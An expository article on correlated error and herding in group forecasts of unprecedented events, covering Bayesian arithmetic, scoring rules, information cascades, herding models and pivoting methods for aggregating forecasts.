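# Correlated error and herding in team forecasts of unprecedented events

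## What agreement between forecasters can and cannot show

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing evidence, when there is no formula or long run of data to calculate it from. Governments, companies and research institutes often give this work to teams, because the average of several people's forecasts tends to be more accurate than a typical member's own. People make different mistakes, and averaging partly cancels them. The mistakes don't cancel when forecasters tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, which is called correlated error. One of its many causes is herding, which means moving a forecast towards other people's by more than the evidence behind them warrants. Both are hardest to detect in forecasts of unprecedented events, such as human extinction or a halt of the Gulf Stream, which have no close past cases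 from which to estimate a frequency.

Suppose ten team members each estimate the chance of an unprecedented event, and all ten answers fall near 5%. They may have arrived at that number for ten separate reasons, or they may all have read it in the same report.

Suppose every member starts at 20% and drops to 5% after finding a piece of evidence that nobody else has. If the pieces are independent of one another, given whether the event will happen, the team's estimate should be lower than 5%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, two such findings together justify about 1.1% and three about 0.2%. If every member instead starts at 1% and rises to 5%, two findings justify about 22% and three about 59%. If all ten members read the same piece of evidence, 5% is right in both cases. Ten matching answers are therefore compatible with a team estimate near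 zero, at 5%, or well above one half, and nobody can tell which is right from the answers alone. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that a forecast mixes what its author alone knows with what everyone knows, and that any weight an average gives the forecast applies to both.

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and that jurors vote independently given the truth. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, instead assume that jurors share one body of evidence and have no private evidence. In their model, the majority's reliability approaches only the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, a thousand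 jurors will be as easily fooled as twelve. Where evidence of some kind misleads one time in ten, no number of jurors does better than 90%. Dietrich and List think most real juries, and many expert panels, share their evidence in this way.

### Where agreement comes from

The plainest source of agreement between forecasters is shared information, meaning evidence that several of them hold whether or not they have talked. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, describe investors who all sell shares after a sudden rise in interest rates. They look like a herd, but each has reacted to the same public news. The two economists call this "spurious herding" and regard it as efficient, but it can still leave a group badly wrong together. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues that when AI models all read the same documents, their errors are nearly identical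 and averaging cancels almost none of the error.

People who hold different evidence may also agree because they have learned to handle evidence in the same way. They may have had the same training, or they may share a reference class, the set of past cases with which they compare the event. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, give an example from life insurance. Trainers assess junior underwriters by how closely their judgments resemble those of their seniors, and underwriters seldom learn whether a judgment was correct, since the policyholder may die twenty years later. We would expect these underwriters to agree whether or not their judgments are good. Two analysts who watch different indicators will also tend to agree if the indicators move together. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled the correlation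 between two judges as a function of five factors: the number of cues available, the correlation among those cues, how far the judges differentiate between them, the weights they attach, and how unreliable the judges are. They found that the correlation among the cues was central.

Forecasters who discuss a question may agree because they have pooled their evidence or because they have followed one another. Pooling gives the whole team evidence that only some members held, and it is the main reason for having a team. Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine 100 investors, of whom 20 think an investment in an emerging market is worthwhile and 80 do not. If they pooled what they know, they would stay out. Instead, they decide at different times without talking, and the first few to decide happen to come from the 20. Several of the 80 see this, revise their beliefs and invest, and others follow, until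 most of the 100 hold an asset that the group's combined knowledge counted against. An observer would find a large majority in either case, so the majority alone does not show whether the group pooled its evidence.

Bikhchandani and Sharma count as herding any decision that a person reverses after seeing what others did, even when the person sensibly infers that the others know something. A narrower definition, covering only movement beyond what the others' evidence justifies, is more useful for judging accuracy but harder to apply, because somebody has to decide how much movement the evidence justified. Anchoring, which is closely related, means staying too near the first number seen or stated. If a team leader opens the meeting with "about 5%", nine people who would otherwise have answered anywhere from 1% to 30% may stay near that figure. People can also anchor on their own earlier estimates,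 which keeps their forecasts apart when they should have converged by now.

Last, people may report a forecast that differs from the one they believe. Bikhchandani and Sharma list reputation and pay among the causes of herding, since a fund manager's contract can reward imitation. An analyst who expects less blame for a mistake that everyone made has a reason to move an unusual forecast towards the consensus, so the forecasts that ten such analysts report will be closer together than their private ones.

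In most teams, agreement will have several causes at once, and separating them afterwards is hard. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that telling spurious from intentional herding in real data "may even be impossible", because many things affect a decision and records of trades do not include motives. Their best suggestion is to remove the effect of public information statistically and see whether any common movement remains. That works tolerably for share prices and interest rates, but for an unprecedented event there is usually no measure of how far the public information should have moved anyone. The word "independent" also needs care, because Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent opinions?* (2013) distinguishes four notions of independence between opinions, and which one applies depends on the evidence people commonly perceive and on who influences whom.

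### Agreement in forecasts and correlation in errors

Agreement between forecasters can be measured as soon as they submit their forecasts. Error correlation, the degree to which two forecasters are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, can be measured only once outcomes are known, and agreement is a poor guide to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did. Superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments on short-range questions, gave it 2.3%. The experts' probability was almost four times as high, but both groups erred in the same direction, by 0.91 and 0.98. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes the same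 distinction for AI models, where research on accuracy has mostly left open whether the models fail together.

A correlation between forecasters' errors does not show what caused it. If two people who have never met both forecast a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a fair coin, both are too low by half when it lands heads and too high by half when it lands tails. Their errors correlate perfectly because of chance, though neither has copied anyone or made a mistake. Any real set of outcomes contains some chance of this kind, which adds to the measured correlation between all forecasters, even independent ones.

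Tight agreement is stronger evidence of herding when the outcome lands far from the forecasts. For large American companies, *Experts' earning forecasts* finds that analysts' errors are about ten times the spread between their forecasts, and interprets this as a sign of strong herding. It argues that if the information was poor enough to allow such errors, analysts reading it separately should have disagreed more. This is reasonable, but it assumes that poor information looks ambiguous. Misleading evidence can look clear to everyone, like the hair at the crime scene in Dietrich and List's example, and forecasters would then cluster tightly around the wrong answer without herding.

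### The Brier score and calibration

Once outcomes are known, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 5% costs 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does. (Some authors double the figure, so that it runs from 0 to 2.)

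Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Goodwin and Wright explain it with weather: a forecaster is perfectly calibrated at 10% if it rains on 10% of the days for which the forecast was 10%. Good calibration alone is a modest achievement, since anyone who knows the overall frequency can repeat it on every question. The other ingredient of a good Brier score is resolution, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes as giving higher probabilities to the events that occur than to those that do not. Take 100 questions, of which 5 turn out "yes":

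| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every question | Yes | 0.0475 |
| 20% on 20 questions (4 happen), 1.25% on the other 80 (1 happens) | Yes | 0.0419 |
| 1% on every question | No, five times too low | 0.0491 |

The forecaster in the last row understates the risk fivefold but scores only about 3% worse. Such a small penalty is a weakness when events are rare and severe. For these events, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under that score, the 1% forecaster does about a fifth worse than the 5% forecaster on these 100 questions. Anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later forecasts can offset that.

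### What goes missing without a base rate

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. A good base rate gives a team a common starting point, and the calculation about the ten members then has a definite answer. Goodwin and Wright point out that the more specific the event, the smaller its reference class. For example, the yearly number of terrorist attacks in the world is easier to predict than the number of terrorist kidnappings in a week. They see no past analogies for the Gulf Stream stopping within twenty years. A large reference class can also mislead, because it samples only the past and will seldom include extreme cases.

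Forecasters have to choose a reference class, and that choice can largely determine the forecast. In August and September 2025, FRI asked LEAP, its standing panel on AI, how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert forecast as 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. Many of the low forecasters started from the record of one problem solved in 25 years. High forecasters mostly ignored that record or argued that AI makes it a poor guide, and pointed to recent AI results in mathematics competitions. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, which gives about an 8% chance that anyone solves a problem within two years and 18% within five, close to the panel's medians. Nothing shows that the panel reached its medians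 this way, but ten people who did would agree closely even if they never communicated and knew nothing about AI.

The outcome of one such question cannot show whether 10% was well calibrated, since an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, FRI suggested to one superforecaster that a single solved problem was not much to go on. He answered that the question had not felt harder than others, and that only people's accuracy would determine whether it was harder.

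Forecasters of unprecedented events also lack feedback. Weather forecasters become well calibrated because they forecast constantly and see the result within days, a feedback loop that Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, describe as short and unconfounded. People who assess major hazards at nuclear plants may get no feedback at all. For a unique event, nobody can check calibration on the question itself. With 100 comparable questions, a true rate of 5% would yield about five events and a rate of 1% about one, so the difference would begin to show. With one question, either outcome is compatible with both figures. Wright and Goodwin conclude that any bias in such a probability will go unrecognised. A forecaster may have a record on other questions, but nobody has been able to test whether skill at forecasting next year's elections carries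 over to forecasting humanity's survival.

As a substitute for waiting to see what happens, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of highly accurate forecasters each predict the other's median forecast, so feedback arrives in days. They call this a "silver-standard" measure, an imperfect proxy that should be trusted only if it predicts things that can be checked. On questions about the far future, two teams with the same blind spot will predict each other very well even if both are wrong. FRI's panel faces a similar limit on artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the question resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that such a system exists, so the outcome is itself the panel's agreement.

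### Three kinds of study and the contact they allow

Most evidence on these matters comes from forecasting tournaments, Delphi studies and expert surveys, which differ in how much contact participants have with one another. In a tournament, many people give probabilities for precisely worded questions, and the organisers score them as outcomes become known. The organisers also decide who talks to whom. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) compares forecasters who worked alone with others in collaborative teams or prediction markets, in the contest that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011. Extensive discussion does not always lead to agreement. In the 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, specialists and superforecasters were about as far apart after four months of discussion as before, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential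 risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). A Delphi study allows contact only through an organiser. Panellists give separate estimates, receive anonymous feedback from the others, and revise over several rounds until the answers settle. Goodwin and Wright note that in most applications the feedback has consisted of numbers without reasons. In an expert survey each person answers alone, so any influence between respondents happened earlier, through shared papers, conferences and colleagues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 respondents, and on one wording of its question about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Results also depend on who answers. When researchers put a slightly altered version of that question to the self-selected audience of a public event, the median was about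 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

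## Models of how forecasters come to agree

A crowd whose errors are correlated is less accurate than its size suggests. The loss can be calculated with simple algebra, but the calculation does not show why the errors are correlated. To explain the correlation, economists and statisticians have built models in which forecasters share some evidence and each hold some privately. They then vary what the forecasters see of one another and what they are rewarded for.

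### How correlation limits an average

Suppose n people estimate the same quantities. Over many questions, each person's errors average zero, so their variance, s², is the average squared error. Any two people's errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

The error of the team's average is the sum of the n individual errors, divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n terms in which a person's error multiplies itself, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) terms in which two different people's errors multiply, each worth rs². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

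[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding people shrinks (1 − r)/n towards zero but leaves r where it was. Independent forecasters would have an error variance of s²/n, so the number of independent forecasters who would do as well as the actual team, its effective number, is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r = 0.3, ten forecasters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 3.26. This effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or 3.33, however large the group. A team of ten would gain more from adding one person whose errors are uncorrelated with the team's than from adding ninety more people of the same kind. Given the right weight, that one person would raise the effective number to 3.7.

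Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general case, in which sources can differ in quality and in how closely they are related. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and they called the upper bounds "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) took up their result and examined what one more expert adds when that expert's errors correlate with the errors of experts already consulted.

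Averaging two guesses from the same person improves accuracy, but less than averaging independent guesses from two people. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment with 428 participants in which averaging two guesses made in immediate succession by the same person was as accurate as averaging the guesses of 1.11 different people. When the guesses were three weeks apart, the figure was 1.32. With n = 2, the formula implies that a person's two errors correlate at about 0.8 in the first case and about 0.5 in the second, leaving aside any error that the whole population shares.

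The formula has two limits that matter for rare events. It assumes that errors average zero, so it omits any bias that pushes everyone the same way on every question, which averaging doesn't reduce. It also gives misleading answers when errors are measured by comparing probabilities with yes-or-no outcomes, because chance in the outcomes then makes everyone's errors correlate. Suppose ten people forecast events that each have a true chance of 5%, and each person is off by about 3 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the others. Chance accounts for 0.0475 of each person's average squared error of 0.0484, so their errors correlate at 0.98 and the formula treats them as equivalent to 1.02 independent forecasters, although all ten are independent. Measuring their dependence properly would require comparing their forecasts with the true probabilities, which nobody knows for an unprecedented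 event.

### One public and one private signal

Ten engineers estimate how high the water would rise in a town if the dam above it failed, which has never happened. All ten have read the same published report, and each has also run one simulation the others have not seen. Economists call the report a public signal and each simulation a private one. Suppose the report and the simulations each have an error variance of 1 square metre, all eleven errors are unrelated, and the engineers have no other evidence.

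An engineer working alone forecasts best by weighting the report and the simulation equally. The forecast's error is then half the report's error plus half the simulation's, with variance 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. Any two engineers share the report's half, which has variance 0.25, so their errors correlate at 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Averaging ten forecasts partly cancels the simulation errors but not the report's error, so the average has error variance 0.25 + 0.25/10 = 0.275. The ten forecasts together are therefore only as accurate as about 1.8 independent ones, even though the engineers have not copied one another or misjudged anything.

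Now suppose the engineers herd on the report, each giving it a weight of 0.75 and their own simulation 0.25. Each engineer's error variance rises by a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.625, and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.9. The error variance of the team's average more than doubles, to 0.569. Most of this damage would be hard to detect from individual records.

If the engineers instead meet, share all ten simulations and average them with the report, they all end up with the same forecast. Its error variance is 1/11, or 0.091, and the correlation between their errors is 1.0. The table adds three more options.

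| What the engineers do | One engineer's error variance | Error correlation | Effective number | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report their own simulation and ignore the report | 1.000 | 0 | 10 | 0.100 |
| Weigh both equally | 0.500 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.275 |
| Herd on the report (0.75 and 0.25) | 0.625 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.569 |
| Repeat the report | 1.000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| Weigh both equally, then all adopt the team's average | 0.275 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.275 |
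| Pool all eleven results | 0.091 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.091 |

Correlation rises both when a team herds and when it pools, so correlation alone is not enough to distinguish the two. The last three teams have identical correlations, but the worst has eleven times the error variance of the best. The effective number doesn't help either, because it measures how much a team gains by averaging its forecasts instead of using one member's, and after good pooling averaging gives no further improvement.

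### Data that can separate pooling from herding

First forecasts recorded before any contact are the most useful thing an organiser can collect, because they show how far each person later moved. They need to come with a record of what each person had seen. Suppose the dam report gives 5 metres and the ten simulations average 7, so the first forecasts average 6. If the engineers pool their simulations, they should end at 6.8 metres, further from the report. If they only exchange numbers and split the difference, they end at 6, and if they herd on the report, they end at 5.5. A researcher needs to know the report's figure to infer the cause from the direction of the movement, and so to judge whether the evidence justified the team's final number.

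Outcomes from a dozen comparable dam failures would probably be enough to distinguish an error variance of 0.569 from one of 0.091, but an unprecedented event provides at most one outcome.

Randomised exposure means choosing by lot who sees other people's forecasts and who does not. Any systematic difference between the groups must then come from the exposure, since both groups have the same access to public evidence. This separates influence from shared information. Whether the influence was warranted is a further question, which needs outcomes or a record of the evidence, because people who move towards a better-informed colleague ought to move. (Researchers who study tournaments have another way of dividing up error, into bias, information and noise.)

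### Information cascades

In the dam example, people herd because they weigh their evidence badly. Banerjee, in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), showed that a crowd can waste almost all of its evidence even if every member reasons perfectly. This can happen simply because people decide one after another and see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them.

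Suppose inspectors take turns declaring a dam safe or unsafe. Before any tests, the dam is equally likely to be either. Each inspector has run a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and hears the earlier inspectors' verdicts but not their test results. An inspector whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own test.

1. The first inspector declares whatever the test showed, so everyone can infer the result.
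2. The second inspector, if the new test agrees, says the same thing. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and the inspector follows the new test. In either case the verdict again reveals the test result.
3. Suppose both said "safe" and the third inspector's test says "unsafe". That is two tests against one, which makes the dam 70% likely to be safe, so the third inspector says "safe". An inspector whose test said "safe" would say so too. This verdict therefore reveals nothing about the third test.
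4. The fourth inspector knows this, has learned nothing new from the third, and faces the same choice. So does everyone who follows.

If the first two inspectors disagree, their tests cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. By the time the eleventh inspector speaks, about 99 teams in 100 are in a cascade, and 15.5% of cascades settle on the wrong verdict. A hundred inspectors who pooled their tests would almost never be wrong, but in a cascade their hundred matching verdicts contain the evidence of only two tests.

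No inspector in the cascade would do better by breaking away, since those who join it are right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% for those who rely on their private test alone. If herding means moving further than the evidence warrants, these inspectors are not herding, and training them to reason better would not help. Later inspectors lose out because they never learn what the earlier tests showed.

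Banerjee illustrates the same problem with 100 people choosing between two restaurants. General opinion slightly favours restaurant A, but 99 of the people have private tips that B is better. The remaining person has a tip for A and happens to choose first. The second person sees that choice, which cancels out their own tip for B, so they follow general opinion and choose A. The third is in the same position as the second, and all 100 end up in the worse restaurant.

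Cascades are both wasteful and fragile because the whole sequence depends on two tests. A single inspector known to have a test that is right more than 84.5% of the time can reverse a cascade, and so can publishing a few more test results.

How far this applies to forecasting depends on how much a report reveals. A probability conveys more than a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". If the inspectors gave probabilities, the first would say 70% or 30%, and after a 70% the second would say 84.5% or 50%. Later inspectors could work out each test result from these numbers, so no cascade could start, and the last inspector's forecast would be as good as if the team had pooled its results. Pure cascades should therefore be rarer among people who state probabilities than among people who vote or buy shares.

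Readers can infer the evidence behind a forecast only if they know what the forecaster had already heard. Suppose several inspectors test a dam in turn, each treating every earlier probability as independent evidence, and the first four tests come out safe, safe, unsafe, unsafe. The first inspector says 70% and the second 84.5%. The third adds up the evidence implied by the two earlier forecasts, subtracts the new unsafe result and again says 84.5%. The fourth does the same with three forecasts and says the dam is 96.7% likely to be safe, although the four tests together justify only 50%. This is herding in the strict sense, and it comes from counting the first inspector's test several times.

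### Forecasters who want to agree

Cascade models assume that people care only about being right. Morris and Shin, in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), studied forecasters who also dislike standing apart. All of them forecast at the same time, and each has one public and one private signal. Each tries to keep a mixture of two things small: the squared error of the forecast, with weight 1 − h, and its average squared distance from the other forecasts, with weight h. The number h runs from 0 to 1 and is the level of herding. If a is the precision of the private signal and b that of the public one (precision is 1 divided by the error variance), then in equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their forecast alone, each person gives the private signal a weight of:

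(1 − h)a / [(1 − h)a + b]

The remaining weight goes to the public signal, which gets extra weight because it is the best available guide to what the others will say. In the dam example, a and b are both 1. With h = 0, the engineers weigh both sources equally. With h = 2/3, they give the report a weight of 0.75 and their simulation 0.25, as in the herding case. With h = 1, they all repeat the report.

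Morris and Shin concluded that publishing information can make estimates less accurate when people care about agreeing with each other. Suppose h, the weight engineers place on agreement, is 0.75, and a published report has an error variance of 20, while each engineer's own simulation has an error variance of 1. Without the report, the average of ten engineers' estimates would have an error variance of 0.1. With it, each engineer gives the report a weight of one sixth, which raises the error variance of a single estimate from 1 to 1.25 and that of the average from 0.1 to 0.625. A widely read report based on thin evidence could do the same to a panel assessing an unprecedented risk, if its members care enough about agreeing.

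Satopää, Jia and Keppo's *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* extends the model to experts who report a whole probability distribution, with a mean and a variance. The experts again weigh accuracy against closeness to the others' forecasts. The penalty for distance is roughly the accuracy an expert would lose relative to the others if they turned out to be right. The equilibrium means are the same as Morris and Shin's. Herding also widens the distributions, most of all for experts whose private signal is far from the public one.

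In one worked example, the true value is 0, an expert's private signal is 0 with error variance 1, and a poor public signal is 1 with error variance 20. An expert who doesn't herd would report a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.95. With the herding parameter h at 0.75, the expert reports a mean of 0.17 and a variance of 5.12. Most of the extra uncertainty is a hedge against being wrong alone, though it looks like modesty about the answer.

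Under this model a poor public signal no longer harms the typical expert's score, because experts who hedge are penalised less when the signal shifts their means. This is reassuring for someone who reads the full distributions, but less so for an organiser who averages the means, which are just as distorted as before.

Satopää and colleagues also examined whether anyone can recover h from forecasts alone. With point forecasts, infinitely many combinations of herding and information fit the data equally well, however many experts take part. With means and variances for one outcome, two combinations remain. In one of their simulations, the true herding level was 0.1 and the private and public signals were equally precise. A herding level of 0.31 with much more precise private signals would have produced the same pattern. The combination with more herding always has the more precise private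 signals, because better-informed people who herd can end up as spread out as worse-informed people who don't. Only several outcomes, with a common herding level and differing information, settle the matter. A single probability for a single unprecedented event is a point forecast, which is the hopeless case. (Statistical tests for herding among professional forecasters need extra assumptions for the same reason.)

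The three researchers estimated the herding level in surveys of professional economic forecasters by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The 2023 published version of *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* reports that experts put about 19% of their effort, on average, into making similar forecasts. Herding rose from 1999 to 2007, fell sharply in the financial crisis and then rose again until 2019. If the ten engineers had a herding level of 0.19, each one's error variance would rise by only 1%, but the error variance of their average would rise by 18%.

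The estimate depends on the model being roughly right, and the support for that is mixed. For each of 471 forecasting tasks in the European data, Satopää and colleagues compared their model with one that has no herding. Their model fitted better in 58% of the tasks. It predicted held-out forecasts better in only 45%, though it was still better on average. In the 134 tasks where the estimated herding level was above 0.3, it did better in 79%. The strong herding that the model detects therefore seems to be real, but many of the smaller estimates could be noise.

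### Reputations and prizes

Forecasters may want to agree so that clients think they are well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled this motive in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006). If clients take forecasts at face value, a forecaster gains by shading each one towards what everyone expected beforehand, because an unusual forecast is more likely to miss and make the forecaster look badly informed. If clients allow for this shading, it disappears, but the forecasts become vaguer.

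Reputation can also make people stick to their first answer. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2025) models two experts who each report twice, where changing one's mind casts doubt on one's competence. An expert who learns that a colleague's first report agreed with hers has more reason to ignore new evidence against it. Under certain conditions, forecasts are most accurate when she is shown some agreements and no disagreements while she revises. If she hears nothing, she can't tell whether the colleague agreed, so she stays willing to follow the new evidence. If one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other, hiding all feedback can be better still. Routinely showing panellists the group's median might therefore do some harm by reassuring them.

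Prizes for the best forecast usually push forecasters apart. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that forecasters exaggerate their differences in winner-take-all contests. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2011), in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, studied how this affects the average forecast. In their model, each forecaster has a common signal and a private one, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to the outcome. An honest forecast has the best chance of landing near the outcome, but it will also tend to be near everyone else's honest forecasts, because they all rely on the common signal. Forecasters who exaggerate their private signals will be close less often, but will have fewer close rivals when they are.

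How far forecasters exaggerate depends on n, the number of private observations each one has, where one observation is as informative as seeing one past outcome. When n is below 1, forecasters overweight their private signal. When n is exactly 1, they ignore the common signal. When n is above 1, their private signals are so similar that exaggeration no longer sets them apart, so they also add random noise. Reporting only the last private observation, as forecasters might if it comes to mind most easily, has the same effect.

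In each case the crowd's average becomes more accurate and the individual forecasts become less accurate. If the engineers competed under the conditions that make n equal to 1, each would report their own simulation, as in the table's first row. Each engineer's error variance would double from 0.5 to 1.0, while the average's error variance would fall from 0.275 to 0.100. Lichtendahl and colleagues estimate that an organisation must tolerate individuals who are roughly 60% less accurate, or worse, to get the full benefit, and they warn against holding a contest and then punishing poor individual forecasts. They also point out that the most famous wise crowd was competitive. The 787 people whose guesses at an ox's weight Francis Galton averaged in 1906 were hoping for prizes, and their average was one pound off. The 2013 journal version of *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* keeps the main result,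 that exaggeration makes the crowd's average more accurate.

A prize for the best forecast on a single yes-or-no question about a rare event can lead forecasters to agree on a number that none of them believes. Suppose ten people have the same evidence and believe that an event has a 5% chance. The best Brier score on that question wins the prize, and ties split it. If all ten say 5%, anyone who says 4% instead wins the whole prize whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 95% of the time. Everyone has the same incentive to undercut the others until all ten say 0%. Each then expects a tenth of the prize, and anyone who alone gave a higher forecast would expect only a twentieth. With more than twenty contestants, someone would gain by giving a higher forecast, so they would not all stay at 0%.

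### Correcting an average by asking about other people

An organiser who has only the engineers' ten equal-weight forecasts cannot recover the forecast the team would make if it pooled its information. Each forecast gives the report a weight of 0.5, so any weighted average of them does too. With pooling, the report would have a weight of 1/11, the same as each simulation. People often describe this as counting the shared information too many times. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* calls that explanation not entirely accurate, because averages also give private information too little weight and so are underconfident. Some tournament organisers correct for the underconfidence by extremizing, which means moving the average further from 50%. The dam example has both problems, since the average gives the report too much weight and gives each simulation 0.05 instead of about 0.09.

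Palley (2016), in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, proposed asking each person for their own best estimate and their guess at the average of everyone else's. Palley and Soll developed the method, which they call pivoting, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). The second answer helps reveal shared information because people guessing what others will say rely on what they know the others have seen.

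An engineer in the dam example knows that the others will weigh the report and their own simulations equally. The engineer hasn't seen those simulations and expects them to match his or her own best estimate, which is already half report. The guess about the others therefore gives the report a weight of 0.75 and the engineer's own simulation 0.25. (These are the weights of the herding case, so an engineer who simply reported what the others were likely to say would be herding.)

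If the report says 5 metres and the simulations average 7, the engineers' forecasts average 6 and their guesses of one another's forecasts average 5.5. The guesses are closer to the report, so the gap of 0.5 indicates that the shared information pulled the forecasts down. The simplest correction, the minimal pivot, moves the average forecast up by the same amount, to 6.5 metres. This reduces the error variance from 0.275 to 0.119, compared with 0.091 under full pooling. The organiser can make this correction without knowing what the report said.

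Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, gives the best correction to a large crowd's average as the gap divided by pw, where p is the share of people who have any private information and w is the weight they give it. An organiser seldom knows either number. The minimal pivot treats both as 1, which makes the smallest correction the formula allows. Rilling proposes moving by twice the gap, the "neutral pivot", and proves that this is the largest fixed multiple that never does worse than the simple average in a large crowd, if the model holds. For the engineers, p is 1 and w is 0.5, so the neutral pivot is the large-crowd optimum. It gives 7 metres and an error variance of 0.100.

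Rilling tested both pivots on twelve data sets, some of them Palley and Soll's own. In their coin experiment, participants estimated the chance that a biased coin would land heads. All saw one shared sample of flips, and some or all also saw extra flips. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for some of the twelve sets. Errors in the first three rows are in percentage points, and the last two rows compare probabilities with yes-or-no answers.

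| Task | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has their own extra flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, some people have their own extra flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Coins, some people have the same extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| General knowledge, first of five difficulty levels | 0.319 | 0.274 | 0.238 |
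| College basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |

The neutral pivot beat the simple average in all twelve sets, though in two of them the difference was not statistically significant even at the 10% level. Palley and Satopää (2023) use the same two questions to give each person their own weight, and their method beat the minimal pivot in eleven of the twelve sets. The neutral pivot did best of all the methods in eight sets.

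The sizes of the gains are less encouraging for forecasting. The minimal pivot cut the error by 29% in the first coin experiment, where the experimenters had built the evidence to match the model. It cut the error by 7% for groceries and by less than 1% for the basketball round of 64, and basketball was the only subject that resembles forecasting real events. The gain was 8% in the third coin experiment, where the better-informed people all had the same extra flips. This probably resembles a real panel, where the specialists have read a literature that the generalists haven't.

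Pivoting is harder to apply to unprecedented events. In the online companion to their 2019 paper, Palley and Soll report that participants' answers drifted towards 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. Minimal pivoting consequently helped most for coins whose true chance of heads was near 50% and less for those near 0 or 100%. The probabilities of human extinction or a halt of the Gulf Stream are mostly near zero, where pivoting can also produce impossible values. If a panel's forecasts average 5% and its guesses about one another average 8%, the minimal pivot gives 2% and the neutral pivot gives −1%. Rilling's comparison replaces negative results with 0%, a forecast that receives an unlimited penalty under a logarithmic score if the event happens. Converting to log-odds before correcting would give 3.1% and 1.9%, but Rilling did not test that version. The neutral pivot also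 struggled with crowds of about five, which is a problem for small teams.

Pivoting also assumes that each piece of information is known either to everyone or to only one person. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, give an example where this holds. The quantity is a sum of independent parts, and each expert sees one private part and one part that all of them see. Asking one expert to predict another's forecast reveals the shared part, so the organiser can calculate the sum without error.

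In a real team, pairs or larger groups of members will share some evidence that the others lack. Frongillo and colleagues model this by letting any subset of the experts share a signal. They prove that the organiser can still pool the evidence perfectly, but needs as many questions as there are experts. On a scale where 0 is perfect pooling and 1 is no better than asking nobody, putting d questions to n experts gives a worst-case error of 1 − d/n, so five questions to a team of ten give 0.5. Some questions may also require an expert to reason about what one colleague expects another to expect, through as many steps as there are people in the team.

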